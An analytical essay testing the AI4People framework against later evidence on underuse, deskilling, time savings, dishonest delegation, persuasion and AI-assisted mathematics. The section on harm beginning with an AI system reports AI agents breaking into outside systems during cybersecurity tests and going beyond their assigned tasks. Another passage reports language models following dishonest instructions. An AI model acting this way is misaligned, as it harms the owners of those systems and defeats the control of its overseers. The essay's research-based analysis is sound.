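Whether the refusal is underuse depends on whether the rate is 3% or 5%, and hospitals that have never used the program are unlikely to know it that precisely. Pagallo and colleagues could reply that any harm is already subtracted from "quality gains". They would then have to estimate that harm, and a rare disaster is easy to leave out of an estimate of ordinary improvements. The calculation also has to include the mistakes that staff make without the program, since preventing those is one of its benefits.

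It would be sensible to refuse the program today, but that could change. If a year of testing and repairs cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%, the program would be worth €3 million a year, and continuing to refuse it would be underuse.

Floridi repeated the 2018 warning about underuse almost word for word in his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In a symposium on the book for the online forum Syndicate, Pagallo praised him for taking the problem seriously and repeated the Italian figure, again citing his own book. Pagallo mainly argued that governments can hardly remove public distrust by command, so they also need "soft law", meaning guidelines and recommendations that carry no penalties.

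The 2023 article gives an example of how this might work. In 2020, researchers in Singapore developed an AI system for choosing drug combinations, involved the medical regulator from the start, and moved from laboratory to hospital ward unusually quickly. This suggests that regulators can speed up the use of AI as well as slow it down. Pagallo and colleagues make the same point about law in general, including the EU's AI Act. The Act was still a proposal when they wrote, and they expected it to treat most medical AI as high-risk. Clear rules may reassure doctors who are afraid of being sued, even though strict ones may discourage hospitals from using AI.

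In his reply in Syndicate, Floridi called Pagallo's emphasis on opportunity costs in health care "compelling evidence" of the economic and social effects of underuse. He also asked for research on how to measure those effects, especially hidden costs and missed opportunities. The request is sensible, but the evidence is closer to a plausible guess until that research is done.

### Present harms and the charge of inevitability

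In *AI for Not Bad*, Moore (2019) criticizes Floridi and colleagues for paying at least as much attention to potential harms as to current ones, such as threats to privacy, and links this to their decision to count underuse as a risk. Moore suggests that, given the harm AI already does, their "good AI society" might turn out to be only a "good bad society".

One reply is that underuse can also cause harm now, as when a patient's tumour goes unnoticed because the hospital never installed an effective detection program. The opening analysis also includes current uses of AI, in parole and credit decisions. But Moore's example of privacy is well chosen, because privacy is in none of the paper's four pairs and appears only later, among the ethical principles.

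Another part of Moore's article challenges estimates like Pagallo's more seriously. Moore points out that AI causes harms its buyers don't bear, such as the carbon emissions from training models and the poor conditions of people who label data. Moore also says a good project should do at least as well as others that use similar resources. A charity still running Windows XP, for example, might do better to upgrade its computers than to prepare its data for AI.

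So using AI has an opportunity cost too. If the hospitals could spend the same €6 million on nurses and gain €11 million, their net benefit would be €5 million, which is €1 million more than they would get from the program even if it never failed. Floridi and Pagallo could accept this without giving up the idea of underuse, but they would have to compare AI with the best alternative, because comparing it with doing nothing can make it look better than it is.

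Another objection is to the paper's opening premise, that AI's major impact on society is "no longer in question". Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark criticised this way of thinking in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), a study of public statements on AI ethics. They argued that such statements treat the technology as inevitable, a view critics call technological determinism, and so limit the debate to how to build it rather than whether to build it at all.

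The charge only partly fits AI4People. It is possible to be certain that AI will change society without thinking that any particular use of it is inevitable, and one of the paper's recommendations is to find out which tasks people should not delegate to AI. The warning about underuse even counts against determinism, since nobody needs to warn a society against refusing something it cannot refuse. (In Moore's article, determinism means the belief that introducing a technology is enough to bring about a good result. Floridi and colleagues clearly do not believe that.)

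The objection still holds in one respect. The 2018 paper defines "use" as good and "underuse" as a mistake, which biases the burden of proof against people who decline to use AI. No equally convenient word exists for declining AI for good reasons. Boucher's "deliberate underuse" comes closest, but it still makes a sound decision seem like a shortfall.

### Telling justified caution from underuse

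People can want AI closely managed and still want its benefits, so public caution is not in itself a sign of underuse. In a 2017 survey quoted by Boucher, 61% of Europeans were positive about robotics and AI, and 88% agreed that these technologies needed careful management. At least 49% must therefore have held both views. Doctors can also hold both attitudes. Pagallo and colleagues cite a study of a program that gives early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians saw themselves as working in partnership with the program and did not regard it as a substitute for their own judgement, even though they did not necessarily understand how it worked.

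Boucher doubts that anyone can always identify underuse, "even in hindsight". One practical test is whether people change their minds when the facts change. Pagallo and colleagues describe how doctors may abandon a program that supports clinical decisions because it produces too many alerts. One team monitored how doctors used such a program and adjusted it in response to their feedback. It then produced fewer alerts, and more doctors adopted it. Their reluctance had helped reveal a flaw in the program. If they had kept ignoring it after the improvement, underuse would have been a more likely explanation.

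Hospitals could apply the same idea in advance by stating what would persuade them. In the invented example, they should accept the program once they have good evidence that the yearly chance of failure is below 4%, provided they have no better use for the money. If trials put that chance at 1% and they still refuse, they should explain why to their patients.

This approach doesn't work for objections of principle. Someone who opposes giving medical records to a private company will not change their mind because the company's program has become more accurate, and that does not make them ignorant or fearful. They can use an estimate of opportunity cost to see how much money would be lost or how many diagnoses missed by holding to their principle, but they still have to judge whether the principle is worth that loss. People who agree on every number may therefore disagree about whether a refusal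 is underuse.

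## How the four pairs compare with later evidence

The researchers whose results bear on the four pairs did not set out to test AI4People's framework, and most studied one kind of task. Their findings can still show whether a benefit or harm that Floridi and colleagues expected has appeared, and whether it came about as they described.

### Self-realisation: what people do with saved time

AI4People hoped in 2018 that automating chores would mean "more human life spent more intelligently". In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied how Americans use their time online, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful the chatbot would be to it, and estimated the effect of adoption from that prediction. Simply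 comparing ChatGPT users with everyone else would be misleading, because losing a job, for example, may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to visit more job sites.

Households that adopted ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites, and leisure's share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points. Their time on productive tasks, such as education and job hunting, did not change. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient and so freed time for leisure.

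The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that adopters' leisure browsing grew to about four and a half times its previous level, and the statistical link behind it only just passes the usual test of significance. Productive browsing did not fall and total browsing rose, so the claim that ChatGPT freed up the time depends on a model of how households divide their time. The records leave out phones and offline activity.

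In Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost* (2026), Blank says that people do not seem to be using the extra time to learn new skills. If so, this conflicts with only part of the hope expressed in the AI4People paper, which also included culture and the company of others. The study counts time on a leisure site as leisure whether the site shows a filmed opera or an argument between strangers.

Findings conflict on whether workers use the time AI saves for leisure or for more work. Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* and found that AI cut its users' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. By the workers' own estimates, the time saved had almost no correlation with the increase in their output. Suh and Oh think workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. But Futurism reports a study, co-written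 by Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, in which more than 80% of workers used saved time for more work and fewer than 10% took time off. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in time diaries from 2004 to 2023 that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, especially where competition left them little bargaining power.

These studies differ in method and period, so they may not contradict one another. They suggest that the benefit depends heavily on who controls the saved time.

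The household data support the paper's concern about unequal distribution. By the end of 2024, 20.3% of high-income households had used ChatGPT, compared with 13.3% of low-income ones, and younger households were more than twice as likely to have used it as older ones. Blank and colleagues describe the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but use grew proportionally faster among low-income households than among high-income ones during 2024.

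### Self-realisation: skills and careers

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI program that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the program arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the program, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

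The doctors may have lost some skill or vigilance, but there are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors with different patients might find fewer adenomas regardless of AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Even with the AI program running, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that in earlier trials, deskilling in the unassisted group made AI look more useful than it was. A change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

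In one of several replies the journal published, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and attend to other things, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. However, the Polish doctors were already working without AI in nearly half of their later colonoscopies, and the fall appeared in those procedures. If the fall was real, alternating between working with and without AI was not enough to prevent it.

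In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured doctors' performance before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

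| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Later work without AI | While still using AI on other days | After giving AI up |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

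The rise among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Some of those doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that phases out its software. But the 2018 paper warned of a malfunction or an attack, which would happen while doctors were still relying on the software, and the Polish study is closer to that situation. Its result, if it holds up, fits the paper's warning about diagnosis but not its emphasis on pace and the unequal division of gains.

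Pace matters more in mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026. Asked about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% of the 266 who answered said it had fallen over the last couple of months. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than three quarters had also lost some motivation for research. One respondent felt that AI had "cheapened" the papers they had written before it. Another feared that universities would pay for computing instead of postdocs.

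This is close to what Floridi and colleagues described, a devaluation of skills so fast that it damages people's sense of who they are. Here it began before most respondents had lost a job. But the survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an "informal temperature check". It also measured intentions, and some respondents who plan to leave may stay. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and answers given after that might have been gloomier.

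One respondent asked supervisors to keep giving students small problems that AI could solve, because students learn from them. This concern about abilities people have not yet developed extends beyond universities. In *The debate on AI and jobs*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape notes that AI can now do much of the entry-level work that used to train newcomers. Pape reports a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and September 2025, but also cites research showing that entry-level hiring was already falling before generative AI.

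### Agency: more code and less honesty

Floridi and colleagues' promise that people would do "more, better, and faster" is easiest to check in programming. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

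For example, suppose a team needs ten weeks for each release, four for writing code and six for design, review and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes about a week and a half, but the release still takes nearly seven and a half weeks, so the team can publish only about 35% more releases. AI increased what programmers could do, as the paper predicted, but much less of the gain reached anyone else. Neither releases nor downloads measure whether the software was any better.

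The evidence on responsibility is more troubling. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could hand the reporting to a machine by choosing a setting between accuracy and profit. Cheating rose much less when participants had to give the machine explicit rules.

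The stakes were small and the task artificial, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a bank manager would cheat. The comparison between the ways of delegating is more informative. A vague instruction let participants profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it, so they did not need the "black box" mentality that the 2018 paper partly blames for the loss of responsibility.

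Explaining the system better would not remove that temptation, though requiring people to spell out their instructions might reduce it. Taddeo and Floridi's proposal to hold every agent responsible would at least cover the person who chose the profit setting. In further experiments, language models were far more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and specific prohibitions usually reduced this without eliminating it.

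### Capabilities: a proof and several break-ins

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). DeepTech reports that a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050.

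This is an example of the "new solutions to old and new problems" that Floridi and colleagues predicted, but one mathematician and an AI system did most of the work, without the better coordination they emphasised. The proof also complicates their picture of control, because it ran to about 17 million lines and mathematicians knew that it was correct before they understood why. They could trust it because Lean's checker is far simpler than the AI that wrote the proof, so people only had to check that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis.

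Few important decisions can be checked like that. No program can certify, for example, that a hospital has ordered the right medicines for next month. In mathematics, control also conflicted with the first pair. Brandenberger and colleagues asked young mathematicians whether they would still want a career in which their main creative task was "proof digestion", helping other people to understand proofs that a computer has already validated.

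Other events in 2026 showed people losing control of AI systems. The independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its Claude models had entered real outside systems in four incidents during tests.

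The 2018 paper predicted that people would lose control gradually, as they handed over more tasks and stopped watching. But in these tests, which the companies were running to find out what their systems could do, the systems went beyond the tasks they had been given. The paper's advice to delegate less would have been of limited use, because nobody had asked the systems to break in.

### Harm that begins with an AI system

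These incidents are hard to place in AI4People's scheme, which sorts harms by what people do. "Overuse" fits better than "misuse", because it covers accidental harm and neither company intended its systems to attack outsiders. But the word suggests that the remedy is to use AI less, and a company that ran fewer safety tests might only discover the same behaviour later, among its customers. Floridi and colleagues recommend special zones for testing AI, but they assume that these zones have built-in protection, which the 2026 tests lacked.

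The paper partly addresses this in its discussion of non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. Floridi and colleagues note that the documents they reviewed leave it unclear whether AI's developers or the technology itself ("Frankenstein or his monster") should avoid doing harm. They say the aim is to prevent harm from either source, including "the unpredicted behaviour of machines", so they recognised that harm could begin with a system's own behaviour. However, their only example is unintentional nudging, and they do not add a category for such harm or revise their list of causes, which are mostly human motives.

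A good reason to keep the categories tied to people is that companies might try to avoid blame if "the AI did it" became a separate kind of harm. The loss of responsibility is already one of the paper's four risks. Human mistakes and AI behavior can also be closely connected, as they were in Anthropic's own account. Someone had mistakenly configured the tests with a link to the internet, but Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that the systems they were entering were real.

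But who should be held responsible for a harm is a separate question from how it started. A company can be fully responsible for a break-in and still need to make separate fixes to its network settings and to the way it trains its models. AI4People's categories allow for holding the company responsible but don't help it fix the training. They also make it easier to believe that the most serious risk lies in what people do with AI, a view expressed in the project's founding statement.

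### Cohesion: agreement and persuasion

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system that reads a small group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement for the whole group. Members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process.

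The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a trained facilitator might have done better. The system also did not check facts. In 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit used AI on a larger scale in Bowling Green, Kentucky, to help summarise the views of nearly 8,000 residents about the future of their area. That exercise had no comparison group, but it shows that the general approach can work outside an experiment.

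Unlike the climate system in the 2018 paper, Tessler and colleagues' system does not nudge anyone. It is closer to the paper's demand that everyone should help to design the solution. Its revised statements also gave weight to minority objections, which might have reassured citizens outvoted in a climate referendum. But endorsing a statement about emissions is much easier than turning down the heating, and the experiments measured agreement rather than cooperation, which was the paper's goal.

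The largest study bearing on self-determination is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025). Its three experiments tested how well 19 language models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

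Floridi and colleagues expected the danger to come from AI's "predictive power and relentless nudging", perhaps without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues studied deliberate persuasion and found that arguments mattered more than predictions about the individual. Changing someone's mind with an argument does not in itself erode their self-determination, since people who think for themselves sometimes change their minds. The problem is the false claims, which listeners can't easily check during a conversation. Many participants might also have stopped reading if they had not been in a study.

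A mediator like Tessler and colleagues' system could have the same weakness. Group members can reject a statement they dislike, but may not notice if someone has trained the system to favour one side among the statements they would all accept.
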